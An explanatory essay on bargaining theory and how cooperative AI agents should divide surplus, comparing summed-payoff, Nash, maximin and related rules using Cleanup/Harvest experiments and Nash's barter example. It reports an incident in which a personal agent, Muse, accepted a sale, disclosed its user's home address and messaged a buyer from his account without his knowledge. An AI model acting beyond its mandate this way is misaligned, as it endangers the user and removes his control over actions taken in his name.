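# Which division of surplus should cooperative AI agents be trained to reach

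## What is divided, and for whom the agents bargain

Two parties bargain when both would gain from a deal but they disagree about its terms. Suppose someone would sell a used bicycle for 60 dollars or more, and someone else would pay up to 100. A sale moves the bicycle from a person who values it at 60 dollars to one who values it at 100, so together they are 40 dollars better off. The price determines how they split the 40 dollars. At 61 dollars the buyer gets nearly all of it, and at 99 the seller does.

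AI agents, programs that pursue a goal on a person's behalf without step-by-step instructions, now do some of this haggling. Researchers who want such agents to be cooperative have often trained them to maximize everyone's total gain. In the bicycle sale the total is 40 at every price, so an agent could maximize it and still give everything to one side. Economists and philosophers worked on the question of which target should replace or complete this one long before AI agents existed. The question gets harder when the people the agents represent are unequal.

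### The parts of a bargain

Economists call the 40 dollars the surplus, which is the amount the parties gain together by agreeing. Muthoo (2000) gives a similar example of a house sale in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*. The owner would accept at least £50,000, the buyer would pay up to £70,000, and they are bargaining over the £20,000 difference.

The disagreement point is what each party gets if they make no deal. Here the seller keeps a bicycle worth 60 dollars to her and the buyer keeps his money. Each party's gain is measured from that point, so a price of 75 dollars gives her a gain of 15 and him a gain of 25. People often end up at the disagreement point. Freyberger and Larsen (2024), who studied haggling on eBay, estimated that for the median product 37% of negotiations end in no deal even when the buyer values the good more than the seller does.

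Some possible agreements are worse for both parties than others. Suppose the buyer and seller settle on 80, but only after a week of messages that takes up 5 dollars' worth of each party's time. Each gains 15, whereas an immediate sale at the same price would have given each 20. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if neither party can be made better off without making the other worse off. The slow sale is not Pareto-optimal, since an immediate sale at 80 is better for both. Every immediate sale between 60 and 100 is, because changing the price only moves money from one party to the other.

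In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) graphed such a set with one party's gain on each axis. When the parties can pay each other money, the graph is a right-angled triangle. In the bicycle example, the right-angled corner is the disagreement point. The seller gets all 40 at one of the other corners and the buyer gets all 40 at the other, and the side between them contains the Pareto-optimal deals. Nash also counted gambles as agreements, so the buyer and seller could agree to toss a coin to decide between a price of 60 and a price of 100.

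A bargaining problem has several Pareto-optimal agreements, and the parties prefer different ones. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, distinguish it from pure coordination, where there are also several good outcomes but the parties don't mind which one they reach. Two friends who have to guess which station exit to meet at are coordinating, while the buyer and the seller are bargaining, because both want a sale but prefer different terms.

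### Why the largest total does not name a price

| Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 70 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 90 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| 100 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

At a price *p*, the seller gains *p* − 60 and the buyer gains 100 − *p*, so their total gain is 40 at any price.

Maximising the total surplus leaves the price open but helps settle other parts of the deal. Suppose the seller also has a lock, worth 5 dollars to her now that the bicycle is going and 15 to the buyer. Including it raises the surplus to 50, so an agent that maximises the total will include it. The agent will also close a sale that might otherwise have fallen through, and it won't sell the bicycle to someone who values it at only 40.

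The same tie appears in an example that doesn't involve money. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood) describes two self-driving cars that can each take a motorway or a beachfront road. Each car scores 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beachfront, less a penalty if both choose the same road. The best total is 8, with one car on each road, whichever car gets the motorway.

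Those scores belong to the cars, though, and the passengers may want something else. The passengers are the principals, the people or organisations the agents act for. If one of them would rather look at the sea, the conflict exists only between the two cars' scoring formulas, and a car helps nobody by competing for the motorway on that passenger's behalf. So a fair division has to divide the principals' gains, for which the agents' scores are at best a stand-in.

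Comparing outcomes in general requires a welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes by scoring each one from the payoffs of all parties. Sourbut and colleagues use the average payoff, which ranks outcomes exactly as the sum does when the number of people is fixed, and they say their concepts don't depend heavily on this choice. Stastny and colleagues name two properties that few people dispute: the highest-scoring outcome should be Pareto-optimal, and swapping the parties' names should leave the score unchanged. The sum has both properties, but an agent guided by it could still sell every bicycle at 99.

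### Money, utility and reward

"Payoff" can stand for at least three different numbers, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

Money is the simplest thing to divide. Utility is a number that represents a person's preferences, and Nash relied on a method that assigns it from choices between gambles. Suppose a seller will accept no less than 60, and we assign a utility of 0 to that price and 1 to a price of 100. If she finds 75 for certain exactly as good as a fair coin toss between 60 and 100, then 75 has a utility of one half. That price gives her half of the possible gain in utility but only 15 of the possible 40 in money.

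The scale of each person's utilities is arbitrary. Multiplying them all by ten, or adding a constant, leaves the preferences they describe unchanged. This is harmless for one person, but it matters a great deal when two people's utilities are added together. If the bicycle buyer's gains count at ten points per dollar and the seller's at one, the total is largest at a price of 60, where the buyer gets the whole surplus, though neither person's preferences have changed. Adding utilities therefore requires a prior judgement about how much one person's gain counts against another's, and preferences alone don't supply it. Nash thought money would often serve as an approximate measure of utility when the sums are small. That seems reasonable for a bicycle sale between two people with ordinary incomes, but much less so for a month's rent.

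Reward, the third number, is the learning agent's own score, which training pushes it to increase. A developer writes a formula for the reward and lets the agent act many times, while an algorithm adjusts the agent's internal settings to make whatever earned a high score more likely. Here, "training an agent toward a target" means only this process.

If a developer rewards the seller's agent for every dollar above 60, training will push it to ask for prices near 100. If both agents instead receive the joint gain as their reward, they earn 40 whether the price is 61 or 99. Training then doesn't push the price up or down, and the price may end up depending on accidents such as which agent tends to make the first offer. A developer can also put a different welfare function into the formula, as Stastny and colleagues did with several, so someone has to choose the rule.

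An agent's reward can differ from what its principal wants. The seller may mainly want the bicycle out of her hallway by Saturday, while her agent, rewarded only for the price, holds out for 95 and loses the buyer. Sourbut and colleagues call this a control problem, which can arise because the agent has the wrong objective or because it is bad at achieving the right one. In either case, a fair division of rewards between the agents would not guarantee a fair division between the people they represent.

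### Where unequal power comes from

Nash assumed that his two bargainers were highly rational, fully informed about each other's tastes and equal in bargaining skill, and he acknowledged that these were idealisations. Most real bargains involve some unequal power, meaning that the principals differ in outside options, wealth, patience or the strength of their agents.

Outside options are the familiar case, as when an employee with a job offer from another firm asks for a raise. Muthoo argues that an offer worse than what she already gets changes nothing, because nobody believes she would leave for less. Suppose the bicycle would otherwise sell for $80. On this view, a rival buyer who offers $70 leaves the price unchanged, and one who offers $90 raises it to $90. Another approach moves the seller's disagreement point to $70 when the rival offers that amount. Only $30 of surplus then remains,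 and an even split puts the price at $85. Theorists therefore disagree about how an outside option affects a bargain, apart from whether it ought to count.

Wealth affects bargaining mostly by changing how much each side needs a deal. Someone who has been out of work for a long time may accept almost any wage, and the employer can then keep most of the surplus from the job. Muthoo extends the point to trade talks between countries, where the poorer country is more eager to sign and so accepts worse terms. Both countries gain from the treaty, but the richer one gains more, so the gap between them widens.

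Wealthier people can often afford to wait longer, but a well-off family whose lease ends on Friday is also in a weak position. In the house sale, Muthoo expects two equally patient parties to settle at £60,000, while a buyer desperate for somewhere to live might pay £69,000 to an owner in no hurry. Risk aversion has a similar effect, as whoever is more afraid of the talks collapsing tends to concede more.

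The agent's strength is the one source of bargaining power that Nash deliberately excludes by assuming equal skill. A car buyer gains this kind of strength by bringing a cousin who used to sell cars. For software, Sourbut and colleagues treat capability as how well an agent achieves its objectives across a range of situations, whatever those objectives are. Agents might reduce inequality in bargaining power a little, since a program can keep haggling overnight at almost no cost for a person who has no time to do it. They might also increase it if better agents cost more, because wealthier people could then buy more skill on top of their other advantages. Even a skilled agent can't change a person's deadline, such as a lease that ends on Friday.

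### Six candidate rules

- The summed-payoff rule chooses the outcome with the largest total payoff.
- The Nash rule chooses the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could have hoped for.
- The equal-gains rule gives each party the same gain over the disagreement point, as large as possible.
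- The maximin rule makes the worst-off party's final level of well-being as high as possible.
- The prioritarian rule maximises total well-being after giving benefits to worse-off people extra weight.

If gains are measured in money, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-gains rules all set the bicycle's price at 80, so a plain sale between similar people is a poor way to tell them apart. The summed-payoff rule allows every price in the table, including 80.

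The maximin and prioritarian rules depend on which party is worse off, which the description of the sale leaves out. Suppose a dollar does equal good for either party. If the seller is far poorer, both rules raise the price to 100, the most the buyer will pay. If the buyer is far poorer, both lower it to 60. The two rules agree here only because the poorer party gains as much as the richer one loses. If the richer person had to lose five units for the poorer to gain one, the maximin rule would still require the transfer, as long as the poorer person remained worse off. The prioritarian rule might not, depending on how much extra weight it gives to the poorer person's gain.

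Much of the argument over these rules is about how far the parties' starting positions should affect the outcome. Under the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-gains rules, a party with a better disagreement point can generally expect a better deal, so advantages that people had before bargaining carry over into the agreement. The maximin and prioritarian rules depend on how well off people are after the agreement. Under these rules, the stronger side may have to give up most of the surplus, and that side, or the company that sells it an agent, may see little reason to accept.

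### Agents that already trade

Developers already face this choice. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents a personal agent that can negotiate for its user, and gives selling a car for more as an example use. The app ranked first in Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT, by 22 September 2026, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*. OpenAI has since released its own always-on agents, called dots.

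*An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) describes an early sale that went wrong in a way that had little to do with the price. Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator, let the agent, Muse, handle the listing for his computer keyboard. Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer arrived late at night, sent a message from Robb's account saying that he was there. Robb learned only afterwards that Muse had agreed to the deal and done all this on his behalf.

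An agent can sell a car for more by finding a buyer who values it more highly, which makes the surplus larger, or by getting a higher price from the same buyer. In the second case, every extra dollar for the seller is a dollar less for the buyer, who may well be using the same company's agent. A habit that training gives to a popular agent recurs in every sale it handles, whereas a human haggler's habits affect only a few sales a year. Where the two agents come from different companies, Stastny and colleagues point to the further risk that the agents have learned defensible but conflicting rules and fail to agree on a sale.

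## Training on the sum of rewards: the Cleanup and Harvest games

The use of the summed-payoff rule to train cooperative agents began with teams. If two robots carry a table, one score for the pair is enough, because nobody minds how it is divided between them. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) treats such teams as one of the field's two main branches. In the other, each agent has its own reward, and these rewards can conflict, as a buyer's and a seller's do.

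Researchers then used the sum for agents with conflicting interests as well. Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman already described this as routine in *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2021). In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), Willis, Du and colleagues count an agent's behaviour as cooperative only if it raises the unweighted total. The sum is convenient because it requires no disagreement point and no view on who is worse off.

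### Apples and a dirty river

Much of this research uses two small video games, Cleanup and Harvest. In the versions that Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) used at DeepMind, five agents move around a grid and earn 1 point for each apple they collect. Each agent sees only the area near it. An agent can also give up 1 point to fine another agent 50 points.

In Cleanup, waste builds up in a river, and once it covers 40% of the water, no apples grow in a separate field. Someone has to leave the field to clean the river, which earns nothing. Each agent does best by staying among the apples while others clean, but if they all stay, the apples stop growing.

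In Harvest, an apple is more likely to grow back when other apples remain nearby. The chance at each time step is 5% with three or more neighbouring apples, 2% with two and 0.5% with one. A patch that the agents pick bare never recovers. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but if they all do, the whole group runs out of apples.

The usual score for a group is its collective return, the sum of all players' points in one game divided by the number of time steps. Suppose five Cleanup players take turns cleaning the river and eat 100 apples each. If two of them cleaned all the time, nobody would lose time walking back and forth, and the other three might eat 200 each. The group's total would rise from 500 to 600, but the two cleaners would get nothing.

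Perolat, Leibo and colleagues introduced this measure and three others in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), because they thought no single number could adequately track such a group. One of the others, equality, is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone gets the same. Equality is 1 when the five players take turns and 0.6 when two of them always clean.

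### Agents that dislike inequality

Selfish learners do badly at both games. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes and colleagues tried to fix this by changing what each agent found rewarding. They borrowed a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed in 1999 to explain how people behave in laboratory games:

*uᵢ* = *rᵢ* − α/(*N* − 1) · Σ max(*rⱼ* − *rᵢ*, 0) − β/(*N* − 1) · Σ max(*rᵢ* − *rⱼ*, 0)

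Here *rᵢ* is agent *i*'s own reward, *N* is the number of players, and each sum runs over all the other players *j*. The α term penalizes an agent for being behind others, which the researchers compare to envy, and the β term penalizes it for being ahead, which they compare to guilt. Their strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With these values, if four agents have 10 points and the fifth has none, the fifth's adjusted reward is −50, while each of the others loses an eighth of a point.

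Players eat apples at different times, so comparing their rewards at a single moment would mean little. The researchers instead compared running totals in which older rewards gradually fade. Each agent learned only from its own experience. The researchers compared ordinary agents with guilty and envious ones.

Guilt worked in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the collective return was high. Envy didn't help there, because fining a player doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, envy worked better than guilt, which helped only a little. A single envious agent among the five was enough to keep the apples growing, because it fined those who took too many, but the fines wasted a huge number of points.

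Timing explains much of this. Guilt and envy penalise an agent immediately for behaviour that does its harm later, and when the researchers delayed the guilt signal, its benefit disappeared. Agents with the guilt penalty were also easy to exploit, and cooperation in Cleanup depended on most of the group having it.

Hughes and colleagues used the total reward to judge their agents but chose not to train on it. With a shared reward, an agent gets credit for apples that others picked, so it struggles to learn which of its own actions helped, and this gets harder with more agents. They also noted that an agent may not have access to everyone's rewards, for example because of privacy, and that agents trained on a group reward adapt too closely to their particular partners.

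### Fairness targets in 2025 and 2026

The two games are still in use. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) tests its agents on both, with the same 50-point fine in Harvest. But the range of targets has changed. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) distinguishes choosing a welfare function that already favours equal outcomes from keeping the total and combining it with a separate measure of inequality. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Mandatory Federations*, keep separate objectives for an agent's own reward, the group's average reward and the squared gaps between individual rewards and that average. They still report collective returns when comparing their method with others.

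A common choice of welfare function is the generalised Gini function, which sorts the players' returns from lowest to highest, multiplies them by decreasing weights, and adds the results. With weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the five Cleanup players score 1,500 if they take turns and 1,200 if two of them always clean, so taking turns scores higher despite the smaller harvest. Equal weights give the plain sum. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that putting all the weight on the lowest return gives a maximin target.

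Another family, α-fairness, has an adjustable parameter α (unrelated to envy here). It replaces each return *x* with *x*^(1−α)/(1−α), or with the logarithm of *x* when α is 1, and adds the results. At α = 0 this is the sum of the returns. At α = 1 it ranks outcomes by the product of the returns, which is the Nash rule if everyone gets zero without a deal. As α grows, it approaches maximin.

Unlike the sum, these targets require choosing whether to measure fairness at every step or over the whole game. Ivanov and colleagues give the example of a controller that hands out one reward at a time to one of two agents. The lower of the two rewards is zero at every step whatever the controller does, so a step-by-step maximin target gives it no reason to alternate, but a maximin target based on each agent's total reward does. In Harvest, their selfish agents gathered about 200 apples per game, and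 agents trained on the sum gathered more than 800. Agents trained on the lowest whole-game return gathered slightly fewer apples than those trained on the sum but shared them more evenly, while agents trained on the step-by-step minimum performed badly.

Maximin is also hard to learn. *DECAF* (2025) points out that the score changes only when the worst-off agent's position does, so most of what the other agents try doesn't affect the score.

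### Who cleans and who eats

Later experiments have compared the sum with these targets directly. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) trained seven agents on Cleanup. With the sum as the target, only two agents learned to harvest, while the others cleaned or did nothing. The group ate about 40 apples per game, with a Gini coefficient near 0.8. With the sum of logarithms as the target, all seven ate similar amounts, and the group ate about 120 apples per game.

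Because 120 is the larger total, the sum also ranks the fair outcome higher, but the agents trained on the sum failed to find it. *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by the same team, used stronger learning algorithms, and the fairness targets' advantage in total apples was slight in Harvest and minimal in Cleanup. Outcomes were mostly more equal at higher α, although training became unstable when α was above 1.

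*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) provides a better test, because its sum-trained players succeed at what they were asked to do. A language model wrote a program to control all ten players in Cleanup, and an AI research agent repeatedly improved the model's instructions and tools. The research agent aimed to maximize either the total score or the score of the worst-off player. In this version, players lost a point each time they cleaned, so a player could finish below zero.

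| Model writing the program | Target | Group's points per time step | Equality | Worst-off player's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Sum | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Maximin | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Sum | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Maximin | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

With Gemini, raising the worst-off player's reward from −211 to 290 reduced the total reward by about 1%. With Sonnet, which was less able to program the coordination, a similar improvement reduced the total by about 18%. In the runs that optimized the sum, the research agent assigned some players to clean permanently. It added a fairness mechanism in none of those runs, but did so in all four maximin runs, which optimized the reward of the worst-off player. Three of those mechanisms rotated the cleaning among players, and the fourth had all players switch between cleaning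 and eating at the same time.

One program controlled all the players, so no player could refuse to clean. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to bargaining, but it isolates the effect of the target well. Fairness targets can also fail. In a comparison run that changed only the prompt, a maximin target produced ten players who cleaned and never ate, which gave perfect equality and a negative total. In Gathering, where all the players face the same situation, aiming for the sum alone gave nearly equal results, so the sum causes the most trouble in games where some player has to take on a job.

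Language models that play for themselves have the same problem. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on variants of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules, and plotted each model's average return against the Gini coefficient. In nearly every team of identical models, fewer agents cleaned as the trials went on. In a Cleanup game with five different models, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning after noticing that another player never did. It earned far less than it had alongside copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. The mixed group still collected more apples than any single-model team except Opus's own, so it would seem to be doing quite well if judged only by its collective return.

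A healthy stock of apples in Harvest can also be misleading. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes earlier work on a version of the game where players can temporarily knock each other out. The agents eventually learned to do this strategically, and the apples grew back because fewer players were left to pick them.

### Multiplying one player's rewards by ten

In the bicycle sale, counting the buyer's gains at ten points per dollar was enough to give him the whole surplus. A developer can favor one side in training in the same way. Suppose two agents play Cleanup, one acting for Ana and the other for Ben. One agent cleans while the other eats, and together they produce 100 apples per game. If each apple is worth one point, the sum of their rewards is 100 however they divide the work.

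Now suppose Ana's developer awards her agent ten points per apple. The total is then 1,000 if her agent always eats, 550 if the two share equally and 100 if Ben's agent always eats. Training both agents on the total pushes Ben's agent to clean all day.

The product of the two returns doesn't have this problem. It is still largest at 50 apples each, because the change multiplies every product by ten. A maximin target applied to the raw scores errs in the other direction, giving Ana about 9 apples and Ben 91, because her 9 apples now earn about as many points as his 91.

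One company might score its agent in cents and another in dollars, which would make the first company's numbers a hundred times larger. If agents report their own scores, each principal also has a reason to exaggerate. Even with honest scores, a small difference in the total can determine which outcome agents are trained to reach. Ivanov and colleagues built a game in which two agents can cooperate for 10 points each, or one can sacrifice itself so that the other gets 21, which raises the total by one point. Their agents learned to make the sacrifice once the shared total accounted for at least nine tenths of their reward.

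### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The best theoretical defence of the sum comes from the economist John Harsanyi, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He imagined an observer who ranks outcomes on behalf of a whole group, and started from three premises:

- Each person chooses consistently between gambles, so that a gamble's utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.
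- The observer chooses between gambles in the same consistent way.
- If everyone in the group is indifferent between two options, so is the observer.

These modest-sounding premises force the observer to add the two people's utilities. We can show this by setting Ana's utility, Ben's utility and the observer's score to zero in the current situation. By the last premise, the observer's score can depend only on the two utilities, so we can write it as *W*(*a*, *b*), where *a* is Ana's utility and *b* is Ben's.

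Suppose a fair coin decides between an option that gives Ana 2*a* and Ben nothing, and one that gives Ben 2*b* and Ana nothing. Ana's average is *a* and Ben's is *b*, so both are indifferent between the toss and getting (*a*, *b*) for certain. The observer must be indifferent too, which means *W*(*a*, *b*) = ½*W*(2*a*, 0) + ½*W*(0, 2*b*).

A coin toss between (2*a*, 0) and the present situation shows in the same way that ½*W*(2*a*, 0) = *W*(*a*, 0), and the same argument for Ben gives ½*W*(0, 2*b*) = *W*(0, *b*). So *W*(*a*, *b*) = *W*(*a*, 0) + *W*(0, *b*). Repeating the argument with other odds shows that each term is proportional to one person's utility. The observer's score is therefore the weighted sum *k*₁*a* + *k*₂*b*, provided that all the options in the argument are available.

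Anyone who prefers another formula has to reject a premise, usually the observer's consistency. The economist Peter Diamond argued for rejecting it in 1967, and his argument fits Cleanup well. Suppose the observer thinks it equally good for Ana or Ben to do the cleaning. Then, by the second premise, tossing a coin for the job is no better than giving it to Ben. Most people would say that the coin is fairer. A defender can reply that if Ben cares about having had a chance, his utility should already include it. That is a reasonable answer for people, but an agent's reward for eating apples doesn't include the value of having had a chance.

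The weights are a bigger worry for a principal who is always the weaker party. Harsanyi's premises allow Ana's utility to count ten times as much as Ben's, in which case Ben cleans forever. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, by asking what someone would choose with an equal chance of being each person. That requires putting Ana's and Ben's utilities on a common scale, which the theorem doesn't do.

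With such a scale, maximizing the sum would often help a poor principal, since an extra dollar usually does more good for someone who has few. Training an agent on total dollars removes this protection, because every dollar then counts the same whoever receives it.

### Do losses even out?

A more practical defence of maximising the sum is that it should be judged over many deals. Suppose two principals' agents can choose between a deal that gives one side 12 points and the other nothing, and a deal that gives each side 5. The first has the larger sum. If chance decides who gets the 12, each side averages 6 points per deal instead of 5. After 100 deals, each can expect about 600 points, with only about a 4% chance of getting less than the 500 that equal deals would have brought. Two principals who expected equal luck would be sensible to agree to this in advance.

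The luck has to be close to equal, though. A principal needs to win at least 5 deals in every 12 to do as well as under equal division. One who wins a fifth of the time gets 240 points from 100 deals, and one who never wins gets nothing.

The Cleanup results give little reason to expect agents to take turns on their own. Xu and colleagues started their seven agents in random positions, so each sometimes began near the apples, yet when trained on the sum of rewards, the same two agents became the harvesters. In the mixed group that Guo and colleagues tested, Opus's share of the cleaning grew over the trials. Threatening to stop cooperating, as tit-for-tat agents do, helps only a party whose refusal would hurt the other side. The agents could track who has lost out and compensate them later, but then they would be following a fairness rule over the whole series of deals in addition to maximizing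 the sum.

### Paying the cleaner afterwards

Side payments offer a quicker remedy. Ana can take the 12 points and give Ben 6, which leaves both better off than with 5 each. Agents could choose whatever makes the total largest and settle the division in money. In the contracts that Du and colleagues describe, for example, one agent pays another to clean the river so that the first can pick apples. This argument is very good for a bicycle sale, where the price is itself a side payment.

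This depends on the winners actually compensating the losers. Following Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, economists often count a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never do. Ana could have paid Ben but didn't, so he has no points instead of the 5 he would have had under the equal deal.

Sharing rewards between agents during training is no substitute for sharing the apples themselves. In the scheme that Willis and colleagues studied, each agent keeps a fraction of its own reward and splits the rest among the others. If every agent gets an equal share of everyone's rewards, this is the same as training on the total. Ben's agent may then learn to clean because it is rewarded for Ana's apples, but Ben gets no apples unless Ana hands some over.

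If Ana does pay Ben, they still have to agree on how much. Suppose they would otherwise get 5 points each. Ben then needs at least 5, and Ana won't pay more than 7. If Ben would otherwise get nothing, he might accept a payment of 1, so the weak bargaining position that left him with the cleaning also lowers his pay for it. Maximising the total doesn't determine the payment, just as it didn't determine the price of the bicycle.

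## Bill and Jack swap goods: Nash's example and the rules derived from axioms

Many formulas could settle the payment between Ana and Ben. In 1950 Nash proposed choosing among them by writing down a few conditions, called axioms, that a reasonable agreement should meet, and seeing which formulas meet them all. Only one formula meets Nash's axioms. It selects the agreement that maximizes the product of the two people's gains. Nash applied it to an example in which two people, Bill and Jack, want to swap belongings but have no money.

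### Nine goods and no money

Nash gave Bill five goods and Jack four, and made up a utility for each.

| Good | Owner | Worth to Bill | Worth to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

The utility of several goods is the sum of their individual utilities, so Bill starts with 12 and Jack with 6. They stay at these levels if they don't trade.

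There are 512 ways to divide nine goods between two people, and most of them are wasteful. To find the ones that aren't, we start by giving Bill everything, so that he gains 22 and Jack loses 6. We then give goods to Jack one at a time, starting with those that he gains most from per unit that Bill loses. The book goes first, because Jack gains 4 and Bill loses 2. The hat, whip and bat come next, and with each of them Jack gains exactly what Bill loses. With the remaining goods, Jack gains less than Bill loses: 1 against 2 for the ball, 2 against 6 for the knife, 1 against 4 for each of the toy and the box, and 1 against 10 for the pen.

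| Jack ends up with | Bill's gain | Jack's gain | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22 | −6 | 16 | – |
| Book | 20 | −2 | 18 | – |
| Book, hat | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| The same and the whip | 16 | 2 | 18 | 32 |
| The same and the bat | 14 | 4 | 18 | 56 |
| The same and the ball | 12 | 5 | 17 | 60 |
| The same and the knife | 6 | 7 | 13 | 42 |
| The same and the toy | 2 | 8 | 10 | 16 |
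| The same and the box | −2 | 9 | 7 | – |
| Everything | −12 | 10 | −2 | – |

Bill and Jack can also agree on a lottery between two neighbouring rows, such as a coin toss for the ball. These rows and lotteries are the Pareto-optimal deals.

### What each rule picks

Four rows reach the largest total, 18, and a fifth comes close. Across those four, Jack's result ranges from a gain of 4 to a loss of 2, which would leave him worse off than not trading. Even if Jack can refuse a loss, the summed-payoff rule still allows the deal in which Bill gains 18 and Jack gains nothing.

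The Nash rule picks the row with the product of 60, in which Bill hands over the book, whip, ball and bat and gets the pen, toy and knife. No lottery gives a higher product. If Jack keeps the knife with probability *s*, the gains are 12 − 6*s* and 5 + 2*s*, and their product is 60 − 6*s* − 12*s*², which falls as *s* rises. If Bill instead hands over the ball with probability *t*, the product is (14 − 2*t*)(4 + *t*) = 56 + 6*t* − 2*t*², which rises until *t* is 1.

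For the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule we need the most that each could hope for without making the other worse off than no deal. Bill's best hope is 18. Jack's is 8.5, which he gets if they toss a coin for the box in the second-to-last step of the table, leaving Bill with an average gain of exactly zero. Nash's deal gives Bill 67% of his best hope and Jack 59% of his. To even this out, Jack has to keep the knife some of the time:

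(12 − 6*s*)/18 = (5 + 2*s*)/8.5, so *s* = 4/29.

If Jack has a 14% chance of keeping the knife, he gains about 5.3 on average and Bill gains about 11.2. Each then gets 62% of the most he could hope to gain.

The equal-gains rule requires 12 − 6*s* = 5 + 2*s*, so Jack keeps the knife with probability *s* = 7/8. Bill and Jack then each gain 6.75.

| Rule | Bill's gain | Jack's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
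| Summed payoff | 14 to 20 | 4 to −2 | 18 |
| Nash | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 11.2 | 5.3 | 16.4 |
| Equal gains | 6.75 | 6.75 | 13.5 |

One benchmark for these rules is a coin toss whose winner takes his best deal. Bill would gain 9 on average and Jack 4.25. Every deal that maximises the total gain gives Jack less than 4.25, and the equal-gains rule gives Bill less than 9. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules give both men more than the coin toss would. Rachmilevitch notes in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* that these two rules always give each player at least as much as the coin toss.

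In Nash's deal, Bill gives Jack the ball, although Bill values it more than Jack does. Of the goods Bill has left to trade, it is the one he values least. Helmedag (2018), in *Barter, efficiency, and money prices*, calls the deal Pareto-inferior because the total gain is only 17, when 18 is possible. But no deal with a total of 18 gives Jack more than 4, so switching to one would leave him at least 1 worse off.

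### Four conditions that leave one formula

Let *S* be the set of all the pairs of gains that Bill and Jack can reach, lotteries included, with no deal at (0, 0). Let *F*(*S*) be the pair that a rule picks from it. Nash's conditions are these:

- Pareto optimality: the parties don't settle for a deal if another would be better for both. If *S* contains a *y* with *y*₁ > *x*₁ and *y*₂ > *x*₂, then *F*(*S*) ≠ *x*.
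- Symmetry: if the two are in identical positions, they gain the same amount. If *S* contains (*b*, *a*) whenever it contains (*a*, *b*), then *F*₁(*S*) = *F*₂(*S*).
- Scale invariance: the units in which we write down someone's utility make no difference to the deal. If we multiply Bill's utilities by *p* > 0 and Jack's by *q* > 0, a choice of (*x*, *y*) becomes (*px*, *qy*).
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing deals that the parties weren't going to choose changes nothing. If *S* is part of a larger set *T* and *F*(*T*) is in *S*, then *F*(*S*) = *F*(*T*).

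Bill and Jack's numbers illustrate the proof that only maximizing the product satisfies all four axioms. Dividing Bill's utilities by 12 and Jack's by 5 turns the deal with the largest product into (1, 1). By scale invariance, any rule that satisfies the axioms still picks the same deal.

On the new scale, no deal has a total above 2. The next highest total is 1.97, for the deal just before the ball changes hands. The limit of 2 holds for any bargaining problem rescaled so that the deal with the largest product is worth (1, 1). Suppose another deal were worth (1 + *a*, 1 + *b*) with *a* + *b* > 0. Bill and Jack could agree to a lottery that gives them that deal with a small probability *ε* and (1, 1) otherwise. The product of their expected gains would be (1 + *εa*)(1 + *εb*) = 1 + *ε*(*a* + *b*) + *ε*²*ab*, which is above 1 when *ε* is small enough. This contradicts the assumption that (1,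 1) has the largest product.

Nash enclosed the real deals in a larger square of imaginary ones, symmetric between the two people and with one side along the line where the gains add up to 2. If Bill and Jack could choose any deal in the square, symmetry would require equal gains and Pareto optimality would require a total of 2, so the rule would have to pick (1, 1). That deal is also one of the real ones, so by independence the rule must still pick it when the imaginary deals are removed. Undoing the rescaling gives (12, 5).

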